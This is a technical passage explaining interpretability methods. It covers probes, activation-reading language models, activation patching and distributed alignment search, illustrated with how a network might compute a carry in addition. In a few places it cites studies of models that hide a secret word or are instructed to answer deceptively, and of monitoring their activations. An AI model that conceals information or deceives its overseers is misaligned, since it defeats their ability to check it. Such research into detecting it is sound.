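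Researchers can also hold out combinations of inputs. For example, they can fit the probe without any sums whose units digits are 7 and 8, then test it on those sums. Holding out sums at random is a weaker test because the probe will have seen 7 + 8 in many other sums. Mehrafarin and Konstas took a similar precaution for a different reason. When they probed states from written chains of reasoning, they kept all the states from each question on the same side of the train-test split because such states resemble one another.

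Testing on new combinations rules out a probe that has memorised the answer for each pair of digits, but not one that uses the threshold rule, since a probe can learn weights for 7 and 8 from other pairs and apply them to 7 + 8. Long carry chains are harder for such a probe because they depend on weights that were of little use in training.

### Decoders that are language models

Since around 2024, researchers have also used language models as probes. The probe receives a question along with activations from a target model, and answers in words. Such probes are among the least restricted. If we give one the target model's activations on 57 + 48 and ask whether the units column carries, it may recover the two numbers and add them itself.

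*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods on questions like which currency a country uses. One fine-tunes the decoder to read activations, and the other, Patchscopes, inserts them into the decoder without training it. With Llama3 as both target and decoder, the fine-tuned decoder answered 64% of the questions correctly, and Patchscopes 38%. The same model scored 64% when given only the original text. With Ministral, another language model, the text alone did better than either method.

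The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama3. The ordinary model matched or beat the fine-tuned decoder on four of the six question types. The decoder could therefore have got most of its answers by recovering the text and using its own knowledge, although the experiment doesn't prove that it did.

In a further test, Li and colleagues trained the target model, but not the decoder, on facts about invented people, such as their favourite food. Both methods scored zero on all six kinds of fact. The researchers then trained the decoder on such facts and used a target model that had not been trained on them. The fine-tuned decoder gave the correct answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the kind of fact. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since each attribute had few possible values, but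 the target's activations can't have supplied the facts.

Later work calls this problem text inversion and tries to avoid it. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes decoders that answer free-form questions about activations, and tests them on information missing from the input, such as a secret word that a target model has learned to hide. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar test on twelve models that hint at a word without saying it. Decoders trained only on the original versions of these models named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. This is better evidence than the currency questions, but the hints are also text, so a decoder might recover them and guess a word such as "moon" without finding the word itself in the activations. Measuring how often a model guesses the word from the hints alone would help.

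*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that kind of comparison on another task, explaining why a model is about to abandon a line of reasoning. The decoder scored 2.10 out of 5 when given activations from the last 50 tokens, higher than the same model given the full text, but only 1.26 when given just the last token's activation. Extra training on specific tasks did not make the decoders better than simple linear probes, and the decoders still often invented details.

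The natural language autoencoders in the test with hidden words use two models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a close match shows the description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does. For addition, "the prompt is 57 + 48" might be enough to rebuild an activation, whatever method the network was using. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

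Some evidence suggests that the descriptions make information easier to use. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares how well Qwen3-8B identifies attributes of a document, such as its writer's native language, from the document and from descriptions of its own activations. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of 32 ways of asking. The comparison is informative because Qwen3-8B has difficulty identifying these attributes from the text. A capable language model could usually work out a carry from the digits, so the activations could offer little improvement over the text.

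## Variables that can be decoded but are not used

A network may not use a variable even when controls show that the network, rather than the probe, computed it. A successful probe shows that the variable can be decoded at a particular layer and position, but the variable can affect the answer from there only if later parts of the network use it.

A little algebra shows how the two can come apart. Suppose that the activation at some layer and position is

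h = g + c·v,

where c is the carry (0 or 1), v is the direction in which the network stores it, and g is everything else. Ignoring some rescaling, a later attention head or MLP starts by multiplying the activation by its own weights W, which gives

Wh = Wg + c·Wv.

Suppose a hidden state is h = g + cv, where c is the value of the intermediate variable, v is a fixed direction, and g is the rest of the state. Each later component, including the final output step, multiplies h by its own weight matrix W. If Wv = 0 for all of these components, changing c in this state can't change the answer. A linear probe can still decode c, because it computes w·h = w·g + c(w·v), and the researcher fits w so that w·v is large, without taking W into account.

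Whether a network can use a decodable variable also depends on the variable's position. If a transformer encodes the carry at the "48" in "57 + 48 =", the carry can affect the answer only if a later position attends to the "48". After the last attention layer, the activations at the "48" can no longer affect the answer, although a probe can still decode the carry from them.

### Why an unused variable can be decodable

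An unused variable may be decodable because the network uses other variables that together determine it. For example, the remainder (a + b) mod 10 is hard for a linear probe to compute from the digits a and b alone. But if the activations also contain the carry c, which is 1 when a + b reaches 10 and 0 otherwise, the remainder is a + b − 10c. For 7 and 8, this gives 15 − 10 = 5. A linear probe could therefore read the remainder from a network that computes only the carry. The same equation gives the carry from the remainder, so decoding both doesn't show which of them the network computed.

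An unused variable can also be a by-product of earlier processing that stays in the residual stream. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) describes a language model that infers how expert its conversation partner is. A probe read the partner's expertise best at layer 8, but changing it did not affect the output until around layer 36. The paper attributes the gap between these layers to the way the residual stream preserves information. That can't be the whole explanation, because a change made at layer 8 should persist as well, unless later layers cancel it or recompute the expertise from the text.

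The architecture and the choice of inputs are sometimes enough to make a variable decodable. If the test uses few distinct inputs, a linear probe may be able to separate them even after they pass through layers with random weights.

Transformers also apply the same weights at every position. An operation learned for the position where the model outputs the answer will therefore run at other positions too, on whatever information is there. Its results may be decodable there even though no later computation uses them.

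A single probe can combine information the model uses with information it does not use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that decodes whether a statement is true from the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Removing the probe's direction from the activations changed the model's True or False answer for 18% of statements. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed the answer for only 7%. Removing another 16 features, chosen because the model's answer was also sensitive to them, changed the answer for 12%, even though it altered the activations less. The probe's direction therefore affected the answer, but mostly not through the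 features that contributed most to it. The result comes from one layer of one model.

### A property that the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode properties that are useless for their task. Their networks classified pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The researchers trained some networks only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the classification. They trained others on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, then probed both groups for tense.

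In one type of recurrent network, the probe was 82.8% accurate when the network had been trained on the past tense alone and 82.9% accurate when it had been trained on mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%. Across four types of network and three properties (tense, and whether the subject and the object were singular), the probe's accuracy never differed by more than three percentage points between the two kinds of training.

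Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. With random initial vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense in the same type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A network can therefore retain a variable from earlier training for a different purpose. This makes language models harder to interpret, because their training covers so many kinds of text that it is hard to name a property they never needed.

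Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which there could be no leftover information like tense. They trained a network to classify whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect which strings contained a c with accuracy well above chance. The probe was less accurate on smaller networks, even though they performed the task equally well, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks retain irrelevant information.

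The probes in these experiments had a hidden layer, so they may have computed part of what they seemed to decode. That doesn't explain the results for tense, because the researchers used the same kind of probe on both groups of networks and found almost no difference between them. The experiments show that a network can encode a property it doesn't need. Showing that a network doesn't use a property requires an intervention, such as amnesic probing, which deletes the property and measures the effect.

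Neuroscientists have had the same dispute about decoding brain activity. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, reject the view that decodable information is strong evidence of what the brain represents. In brain scans they cite, a linear decoder recovered visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but only 65% from V5/MT, which specialises in motion. Decoding can also fail when the information is present. Scans of some areas in macaques did not reveal whose face the animal was seeing, although recordings from single neurons there did. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, temporarily silenced LIP, an area whose activity follows monkeys' decisions about the direction of motion, and the decisions hardly changed. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues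 (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue. Their monkeys became less likely to choose targets on the side opposite the silenced area, but this bias faded within a few hundred trials, while the tissue was still inactive. Other areas apparently compensated, so a lack of effect after silencing an area doesn't prove that it normally plays no part.

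### Extracting a digit in another base

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, give a particularly clear example, because their task has an explicit formula. The network receives a number N, a base B and a position D, and must give the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 500, B = 7 and D = 2, one computes 7² = 49, divides 500 by 49 to get about 10.2, rounds down to 10, and takes the remainder after division by 7, which is 3. In base 7, 500 is 1313, and the third digit from the right is indeed 3.

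Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on test prompts that paired numbers with bases they had seen separately but never together. The researchers then fitted linear probes for each quantity in the formula and measured R², the share of the variation in a quantity that the probe accounts for. They compared these probes with a linear regression that received only N, B and D.

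| Quantity | Best probe (R²) | Where the probe did best | Regression on N, B and D (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | 1.00 | D position, layer 0 | 0.25 |
| N / B^D | 0.96 | D position, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| N / B^D, rounded down | 0.96 | D position, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| Answer | 0.94 | Output position, layer 9 | 0.33 |

The quantities seem to appear in the order the formula requires, and the regression on the inputs does much worse than the probes. A reader who saw only this table might well conclude that the networks compute the formula step by step.

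One reason for doubt is that probes could already decode the intermediate quantities fairly well from networks with their initial random weights, in some cases almost as well as after training. For the two quotients, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network's R² and a perfect score. It closed 98% of the gap for B^D and 89% for the answer.

The quotients can also be approximated closely without division. When D is 0, the quotient is N itself, which can be as large as 999, but when D is higher, the quotient is usually much smaller. In base 20, if D is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, a probe that output N when D is 0 and the same small number otherwise would have an R² of about 0.998. The regression on N, B and D can't make this approximation because it adds a separate contribution from each input, so its low score doesn't show that the networks do much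 more than approximate the quotients in this way.

To find out what the networks use, the researchers first blocked the output positions from attending to the D position at selected layers. Blocking layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, and blocking layers 2 to 9 left it at 91%. When they also blocked layer 1, accuracy fell to 35%. Attention in layer 1 reads the activations that leave layer 0, so the output positions depend heavily on what the D position contains at that point, before the quotients are most decodable. But the quotients are already partly decodable there, so the timing doesn't show which information the output positions read.

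A more specific test used activation patching. For each test prompt, the researchers ran a second prompt, the donor, with a different answer. At every layer, they replaced what the output positions read from the D position with what those positions read there in the donor run, and kept the other inputs from the original run.

Suppose the original prompt is for position 2 of 500 in base 7, and the donor prompt is for position 2 of 300 in the same base. The rounded quotients are 10 and 6, so the answers are 3 and 6. If the output positions read the quotient from the D position, the patch should change the answer from 3 to 6. But when the donor differed only in N or only in B, the networks gave the original answer every time. When it differed only in D, they gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time.

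The output positions therefore receive from the D position which digit the prompt requests, and nothing about N or B that affects the answer. This rules out that they use any of the intermediate quantities from that position, including B^D, which the probe had decoded perfectly, because a donor with a different base would have a different B^D whenever D is at least 1.

The quantities could still reach the output by another path, so Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention connections that was enough to perform the task. Keeping about 20% of the connections preserved 93.4% accuracy. These connections carried N, B and D to the output positions along mostly separate paths. They tried several thresholds for keeping a connection, and none consistently produced a path that combined all three quantities before the output.

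Darade and Thorat's experiments show that the D position doesn't supply the intermediate quantities, but they do not claim that the networks never follow the formula. They did not work out how the output positions combine N, B and D, and a step-by-step procedure could run there.

The training method may also have encouraged this arrangement. Darade and Thorat trained the networks on all six orders of N, B and D, although they mostly tested them with D last. Each position can read only earlier positions, so the D position can hold a quotient only in the two orders where N and B both come before it. Combining the inputs at the output works for all six. A network that always received D last might well compute the quotient at the D position and use it.

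### Brackets and object counts

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a similar difference between what can be decoded and what is used in small networks that complete strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). To choose the correct closing bracket, a network must find the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could decode how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing the decoded directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Preventing each closing bracket from attending to its partner reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with one point for blocking a random connection. Further tests suggested that attention does use some of the decoded information about nesting to find the partner, although the removal experiment alone would have made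 this information look irrelevant.

A variable can also matter at a place where a probe can hardly decode it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count the black shapes on a grid, which contained between one and ten. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and produces its answer from an extra token called CLS. The network counted perfectly on both the training and test images.

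Huang and Chang took an image with two shapes, A and B, and removed B to make a second image. They copied the activation at A's patch from the run on the first image into the run on the second. Shape A was the same in both images, so copying an activation that described only A should have made no difference. But in the middle layers, the copy changed the answer from one to two, and copying in the other direction changed it from two to one. The activation at A's patch must therefore have contained some information about the rest of the image.

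Probes for the total count did poorly on the shapes' patches in these middle layers. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate, but copying the patches no longer changed the answer. Probes decoded the count from the CLS token with more than 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only in the final layers.

The network uses only the CLS token after the last layer, so the patches can't affect the answer at that point, whatever information they hold. The mismatch in the middle layers may arise partly because the two tests had different requirements. The probe had to identify one of ten exact counts, while the patching test could succeed if the activation merely distinguished one shape from several. Tests with more shapes fit this explanation. Copying one shape's activation from an image with three shapes into an image with only that shape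 raised the answer from one to two, never to three. The patches seem to carry a rough signal about the total that influences the answer without specifying the exact count.

Huang and Chang suggest that attention transfers this signal from the patches to the CLS token in the middle layers and has finished by the end of the network. They call this account preliminary. They tested 20 pairs of images on a single trained network, and the probes may have had too few examples to learn from, since the dataset had only 1,000 images.

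### What a failed probe shows

A failed probe shows only that a particular kind of probe, trained on a given number of examples, could not extract the variable at a given place in the network. The information is almost always there anyway, because a transformer's activations usually identify the whole input. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probe result can be more meaningful than a positive one. This would be right if failure meant that the information was absent, since a network can't use information it doesn't have.

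Failure to decode a variable is more informative when the same kind of probe succeeds on a comparable variable, because the success makes it less likely that the method or the amount of data caused the failure. In the network that computed a² − b², for example, this kind of probe decoded a² but not a + b.

The layer with the highest probe accuracy can also be the wrong place to intervene. In the model that inferred its partner's expertise, the layers where interventions changed the output had little decodable signal. A researcher who intervened only at the layer with the best probe would have concluded that the model didn't use the partner's expertise.

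An intervention that has no effect is also ambiguous unless there is evidence that it could have worked. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an attempt to change a language model's answer by shifting its activations in the direction a probe was most sensitive to. The researchers first did this just before the model gave its answer, and none of 400 answers changed. They had decided in advance that failure at this point would make the experiment uninterpretable, so they drew no conclusion about whether the model used the decoded information. When they instead copied whole activations from another point in the text, the next answer the model mentioned changed to the intended one in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when they copied from a random point.

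Darade and Thorat's experiment passes this kind of check. Their patch changed nearly every answer when the donor differed in D, so a faulty patch can't explain why no answers changed when the donor differed in N or B.

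## Replacing a decoded value and checking the answer

If a network uses a decoded carry to work out its answer, then changing the carry inside the network should change the answer to the one the addition procedure gives with the new carry. That result would answer the objection that the carry may be decodable but unused. It can also count against other methods the network might be using, if the researcher picks sums for which those methods predict a different answer.

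### A sum with the wrong carry

Suppose a researcher runs a network on 57 + 48 and replaces the part of its activations thought to hold the units carry with the same part from a run on 21 + 32, the donor, where 1 + 2 = 3 and nothing carries. If the network adds column by column, the units column of 57 + 48 still gives the digit 5, but the tens column now gives 5 + 4 + 0 = 9 instead of 10 and carries nothing. The network should then answer 95 instead of 105.

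This is the answer to neither sum, since 57 + 48 is 105 and 21 + 32 is 53. Almost any damage to the activations could turn 105 into something else, and a patch that copied too much could produce 53. To reach 95, the network has to combine the digits of one sum with the carry of the other. Different answers would suggest that the patch did something else:

| Answer after the patch | What would explain it |
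|---|---|
| 105 | Nothing later uses the patched part |
| 53 | The patch transferred the whole donor sum or its answer |
| 93 | The patch transferred the units digits, giving 51 + 42 |
| 155 | The patch transferred the tens digit of the donor's answer |
| 195 | The tens digit changed, but the leading 1 did not |
| 95 | The patch transferred the carry |

The last two rows differ because of the second carry. The tens digits of 57 and 48 add up to 9, so the units carry decides whether the tens column carries as well. A network that adds column by column can reach 95 only if the patch also changes the tens carry, which removes the leading 1. In 27 + 48 = 75, the same patch should change only the tens digit and give 65.

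A network that kept a rough total could also pass this test, because removing the carry lowers the answer by ten under either method. A second patch can distinguish the two methods. The researcher again removes the units carry from 57 + 48, but holds the tens carry at its original value of 1. A column procedure then writes 9 in the tens column and 1 in front of it, giving 195. A network that only subtracted ten from a total would not be expected to give this answer.

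The opposite swap, which patches the carry from 57 + 48 into 52 + 41, should raise the answer from 93 to 103. Patching the carry from 36 + 27 into 57 + 48 should leave the answer at 105, because both sums carry. If that answer changes, the patch is transferring more than the carry.

### Edits that change what a probe reads

A researcher who already has a linear probe can use it to edit the activation h. If the probe's score is s = w·h + b, the smallest change that moves the score to a new value s* is

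h′ = h + (s* − s) w / |w|²,

where |w|² is the sum of the squared entries of w. The researcher then runs the remaining layers on h′.

However, w may not be the direction in which the network stores the carry. Suppose the first entry of an activation is c + n, where c is the carry and n is an unrelated quantity, and the second entry is n. A probe can recover c exactly by subtracting the second entry from the first, so w = (1, −1). Changing the probe's reading from 1 to 0 by moving the activation along w adds (−0.5, 0.5). This removes only half the carry from the first entry and alters n in the second. If the answer stays the same, the network may still use the carry, since the edit did not properly remove it.

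For a nonlinear probe, the researcher can take repeated small steps,

h ← h − η ∇L,

where L measures how far the probe's output is from the desired value, ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest as h changes, and η sets the step size. The steps stop when the probe reads the new value. Researchers have edited board states in Othello networks in this way. The method can find any change that alters the probe's output, including one that makes no difference to the network.

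Both kinds of edit can also mislead when the probe computes the variable itself. If the probe adds the units digits and checks whether they reach 10, an edit can change the probe's output by altering the encoded digits. For example, it might change the 7 and 8 in 57 + 48 to something like 4 and 5, and the network would then answer 99, as for 54 + 45. Removing only the carry should give 95, but a researcher who checked only whether the answer changed would count 99 as a success.

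### Swapping between two runs

An interchange intervention takes the new value from another run, so the researcher doesn't have to decide how far to push the activation. For a single direction v of length 1, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write the swap in a form equivalent to

h′ = h_orig + (v·h_donor − v·h_orig) v.

The formula removes the original amount of v, adds the donor's amount and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. If the variable takes up several perpendicular directions, the researcher swaps the amount along each of them.

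One successful swap could be luck, so researchers repeat it over many pairs of inputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is

accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[N(oᵢ, dᵢ) = P(oᵢ, dᵢ)], summing over n pairs.

Here N(oᵢ, dᵢ) is the network's answer to the original input oᵢ after a patch from donor dᵢ, and P(oᵢ, dᵢ) is the procedure's answer after the same swap. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. For 57 + 48 with the donor 21 + 32, P is 95, so the bracket is 1 only if the network also answers 95.

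The choice of pairs affects what a score means. If all digits are equally common, two random sums have the same units carry 0.45² + 0.55² = 50.5% of the time. The swap should change nothing for those pairs, so a patch with no effect would score about 50% in a network that adds correctly.

### Learning which directions to swap

The researcher rarely knows in advance which directions hold a variable, and testing individual units can miss it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1. Its two hidden units are

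H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it outputs "true" when H₁ + H₂ is above 1.8.

The proposed procedure stores x₁ and x₂ separately, then checks whether both are 1. If we replace x₁ in the original input (0, 1) with its value from (1, 1), the procedure has two 1s and outputs "true". Copying H₁ from the network's run on (1, 1) into its run on (0, 1) gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false", which seems to contradict the procedure.

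But the hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back gives x₁ as the first coordinate and x₂ as the second. If we copy that first coordinate and then restore the rotation, H₁ + H₂ = 1.88 and the network outputs "true". So the network does store the two inputs separately, although each hidden unit contains a mix of both.

Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns such a rotation. The researcher chooses a layer, a position and a number of coordinates, k. For each pair of inputs, the method rotates both activations with a matrix R, copies the first k coordinates from the donor, and rotates the result back:

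h′ = Rᵀ[D R h_donor + (I − D) R h_orig].

D keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, I − D does the reverse, and Rᵀ undoes the rotation. The network then continues its computation from h′. Training adjusts R, but not the network's weights, so that the network's output matches the procedure's answer after the swap.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to small networks that received four objects, w, x, y and z. The networks had to output "true" if both pairs, (w, x) and (y, z), matched or if neither did. The natural procedure works out whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the results. In a network with 16 units per layer, the best rotation for these two variables reached 100% accuracy at the first layer. A search over groups of units reached only 60%. A rival procedure that stored the identity of w and did everything else in one step scored about 50%, no better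 than guessing. These figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best of three attempts, measured on the input pairs used to train the rotation.

Their second experiment shows that a perfect score can still leave it unclear which variable the network stores. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" instead of "car". The proposed procedure has one variable for whether the first word entails the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. A rotation at layer 9 matched this procedure perfectly. But within the part that seemed to hold the entailment relation, they could swap the identity of one word separately, with 97% to 98% accuracy. BERT was storing the two words there, and swapping both had the same effect as swapping the relation between them. The same search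 inside the equality variable w = x found no separate identity for w.

A carry could be ambiguous in the same way. A network might use one copy of the units digits to write the last digit and another to work out the carry. Swapping the second copy would turn 105 into 95, even though the network had not yet computed a carry. To test this, a researcher could try to replace only one digit in that copy. Changing the 7 to a 1 should remove the carry, since 1 + 8 = 9, while changing it to a 3 should keep the carry. If the patched part holds only the carry, it should contain no separate digit to replace.

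### The carry benchmark

In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues applied these methods to two-digit addition in Google's Gemma-2 2B and Meta's Llama-3.1 8B. At each layer, they tested the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number. They used only pairs for which the model answered both sums correctly. They trained distributed alignment search on about 30,000 examples to swap 16 coordinates.

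They also tested a method that learns which entries of the activation to swap without rotating it, and a swap of the whole activation. The scores are interchange-intervention accuracies in percent, first averaged over the layers and then for the best layer:

| Method | Gemma-2, average | Gemma-2, best | Llama-3.1, average | Llama-3.1, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 31 | 35 | 54 | 65 |
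| Selected entries | 33 | 43 | 47 | 58 |
| Whole activation | 29 | 35 | 35 | 45 |

Half of the test pairs were random, and the other half always required the answer to change. A patch with no effect would get about half of the random pairs right and none of the others, averaging roughly 25%. Mueller and colleagues consider the Gemma-2 scores to be at chance and the Llama-3.1 scores to be only a faint sign of a carry. They suggest that the models differ because a two-digit number is one token in Llama-3.1 but two in Gemma-2.

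Some of the pairs also make a positive result hard to interpret. In one of the paper's examples, the original is 17 + 75 and the donor is 11 + 71. Removing the carry should change the original's answer from 92 to 82, which is also the donor's answer. A patch that copied the donor's whole answer, or just its tens digit, would therefore count as a successful swap of the carry. Mueller and colleagues suspected this confusion when an apparent carry at the last token disappeared on random pairs. Another pair in the paper avoids the problem. With 30 + 47 as the donor, the answer to 17 + 25 should change from 42 to 32, while the donor's answer is 77.

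The low scores give little evidence that these models use column addition in the form the benchmark tested. They don't prove that the models never compute a carry, because the models may encode it nonlinearly, as Mueller and colleagues point out, or spread it over several positions.

A later competition on the same benchmark did not improve the result for the carry. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe an entry that extended distributed alignment search with a simple nonlinear function. On a different task in Llama-3.1, isolating the country a city belongs to, it raised average accuracy from 58% to 70%. On the carry, it averaged 53% and reached 65% at the best layer, no better than the original method. The team behind this entry also submitted a more flexible method but had no result for it on the carry. Arad and colleagues warn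 that a flexible enough method can learn the variable itself, and call for more controls.

### A dormant pathway

A patch may produce exactly the predicted answer by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen with two directions in an activation. The activation's value along the first direction differs between the two runs but has no effect on later computation. Its value along the second can change the answer but is the same in both runs. A patch along a mixture of the two directions can use the difference in the first value to change the second, and so change the answer.

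For example, suppose that the first entry of an activation is 1 when the units column carries and −1 when it doesn't, and that no later layer uses this entry. The second entry is 0 for both 57 + 48 and 21 + 32, so their activations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The network normally gets the carry by another route, but later layers do read the second entry and would drop the carry if it fell to −1.

Next we swap the component along v = (1, 1)/√2. This component is 0.71 in the original and −0.71 in the donor, so the patch subtracts 1.41v, or (1, 1), from the original, leaving (0, −1). Later layers read only the second entry, which is now −1, so the network answers 95. It would be wrong to conclude that this activation normally supplies the carry, because without the patch the second entry never varies with the carry.

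Distributed alignment search can find such a direction because it trains the rotation to produce the predicted answer. This can happen in many ways in an MLP's hidden units, because the MLP maps their long vector to a shorter one and so must map many directions to zero.

Makelov and colleagues found a case in a language model that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". A direction in one MLP seemed to hold information about the positions of the names, even though that MLP contributes very little to the task. Further tests supported another direction they found for the same information, and they argue that searches in the residual stream are less prone to this error.

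Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. They consider it implausible that so many MLPs would instead really contain two signals about the variable that normally cancel each other.

Swapping the whole activation exposes the problem in the two-entry example. The swap replaces (1, 0) with (−1, 0), so the second entry stays at 0 and the answer stays at 105. A researcher can also remove the unread part of v, leaving (0, 1). Both runs have the same component along (0, 1), so swapping that component no longer has any effect.

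This diagnosis is disputed, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 reply by Wu and colleagues among the counterarguments. A small change to the example shows why a direction isn't discredited just because later layers don't read part of it. Suppose that both entries are 1 with a carry and −1 without one, and later layers still read only the second. Swapping along the same v changes (1, 1) to (−1, −1). Half of v is still unread, but the second entry now holds the carry, and swapping it alone would also give 95. The direction should therefore be judged by whether the part that later layers read varies with the carry in normal runs.

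In the whole-activation test, if the activation also holds the digits, swapping all of it may give 53 even when v correctly isolates the carry, so the suspicious result is an unchanged answer, not 53.

### Activations outside the normal range

The patched activation (0, −1) in the first version of the example is unlike either of the activations it was made from. Mueller and colleagues mention that patching from real inputs has the advantage of giving components only values they would actually have on some input. Adding noise or setting a component to a constant doesn't guarantee this. But the advantage applies fully only when the researcher replaces a whole component. Swapping one direction combines part of one activation with the rest of another, and perhaps no input produces that combination.

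The later layers were not trained on such activations, so their response may be weak evidence of how the network normally works. A patch could change the answer to 95 by activating a mechanism that is usually inactive. It could also fail to change the answer because it disrupts later layers that do use the carry.

The swap must put the network in a state it has never been in, because column addition always produces a carry when the units digits are 7 and 8. But if the network adds by columns, the activations from which it chooses the tens and hundreds digits should look much the same after the swap as they do for 52 + 43 = 95. That sum has the same tens digits as 57 + 48, the same last digit in its answer, and no carry.

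A researcher could measure the distance between the patched activations and those from a normal run, then compare it with the usual distance between two normal runs that have the same tens digits and carry. If the patched activations lie much further away, even the predicted answer is weak evidence. Changes of the same size in random directions are also a useful control because they show how often disruption alone produces that answer.

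### When the map does the work

Distributed alignment search can only rotate activations. A network might encode a carry nonlinearly, and it seems natural to allow more flexible maps that could find it. Sutter and colleagues prove that with no restriction on the map, a perfect match means almost nothing. The map has to be invertible, so that the researcher can transform the activation, swap some of the new coordinates and transform it back. Their theorem requires five conditions:

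- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has room for the procedure's variables in the order in which the procedure computes them.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, for any procedure that solves the same task as the network, some invertible map makes the two match on every swap of values taken from real inputs. A network that adds correctly could therefore appear to add column by column under one map and to use a quite different procedure under another.

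In outline, this is possible because each input produces a different activation, so the map can distinguish the combination of "everything else from 57 + 48" and "carry from 21 + 32" from all others. The third condition guarantees that some activation makes the network answer 95, and the map can assign that activation to this combination. It can do the same for every other pair. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, and the result resembles a lookup table of swaps.

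An intervention can have the same problem as a probe that computes the variable itself. A powerful map can compute the answer the procedure would give after a swap, then find an activation that produces it. The later layers only turn that activation into the output. The result looks more convincing than a probe's accuracy because the intervention does change the answer.

Sutter and colleagues trained some of these maps, using reversible neural networks, because the theorem doesn't show that they are easy to learn. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, rotations had worked well in early layers and badly in the third. The flexible maps worked almost perfectly in every layer, so the results no longer suggested that the variables were in particular layers. The maps exceeded 80% accuracy even on networks with random initial weights, but they stayed near 50% for the procedure that stores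 only the identity of the first object. Further experiments suggested that the maps were too small, since the activations seemed to contain the information.

The researchers then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on completing a sentence with the right person's name. The proposed procedure has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the two names appear. At every size, the maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on models with random initial weights, which can't do the task at all.

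These results go beyond the theorem, because untrained networks don't meet its fifth condition. They also expose a limit of the accuracy score. If the donor is identical to the original, the map returns the same activation, so the swap changes nothing. The untrained model then gives its usual wrong answer, while the procedure gives the right one. Researchers should check the unpatched answers before they interpret the patched ones, because the procedure can't explain how a network solves a task if the network gets the task wrong.

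Restricting the map to rotations removes much of this freedom. In the largest Pythia model, a flexible map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout training, but rotations did so only once the model was fully trained. Their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the unpatched model, so some of their accuracy may have come from the rotations themselves.

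Testing an untrained network of the same size gives an estimate of how much the map contributes. Geiger and colleagues ran this control with rotations on networks that did no better than chance. They found nothing in small networks, but interchange-intervention accuracy rose when the hidden layer was many times larger than the 16-dimensional input, because there was more random structure to search through. They take the control as reassurance that the method can't build a new behaviour from random structure. The rise in large networks makes this less reassuring for language models, whose activations have thousands of entries.

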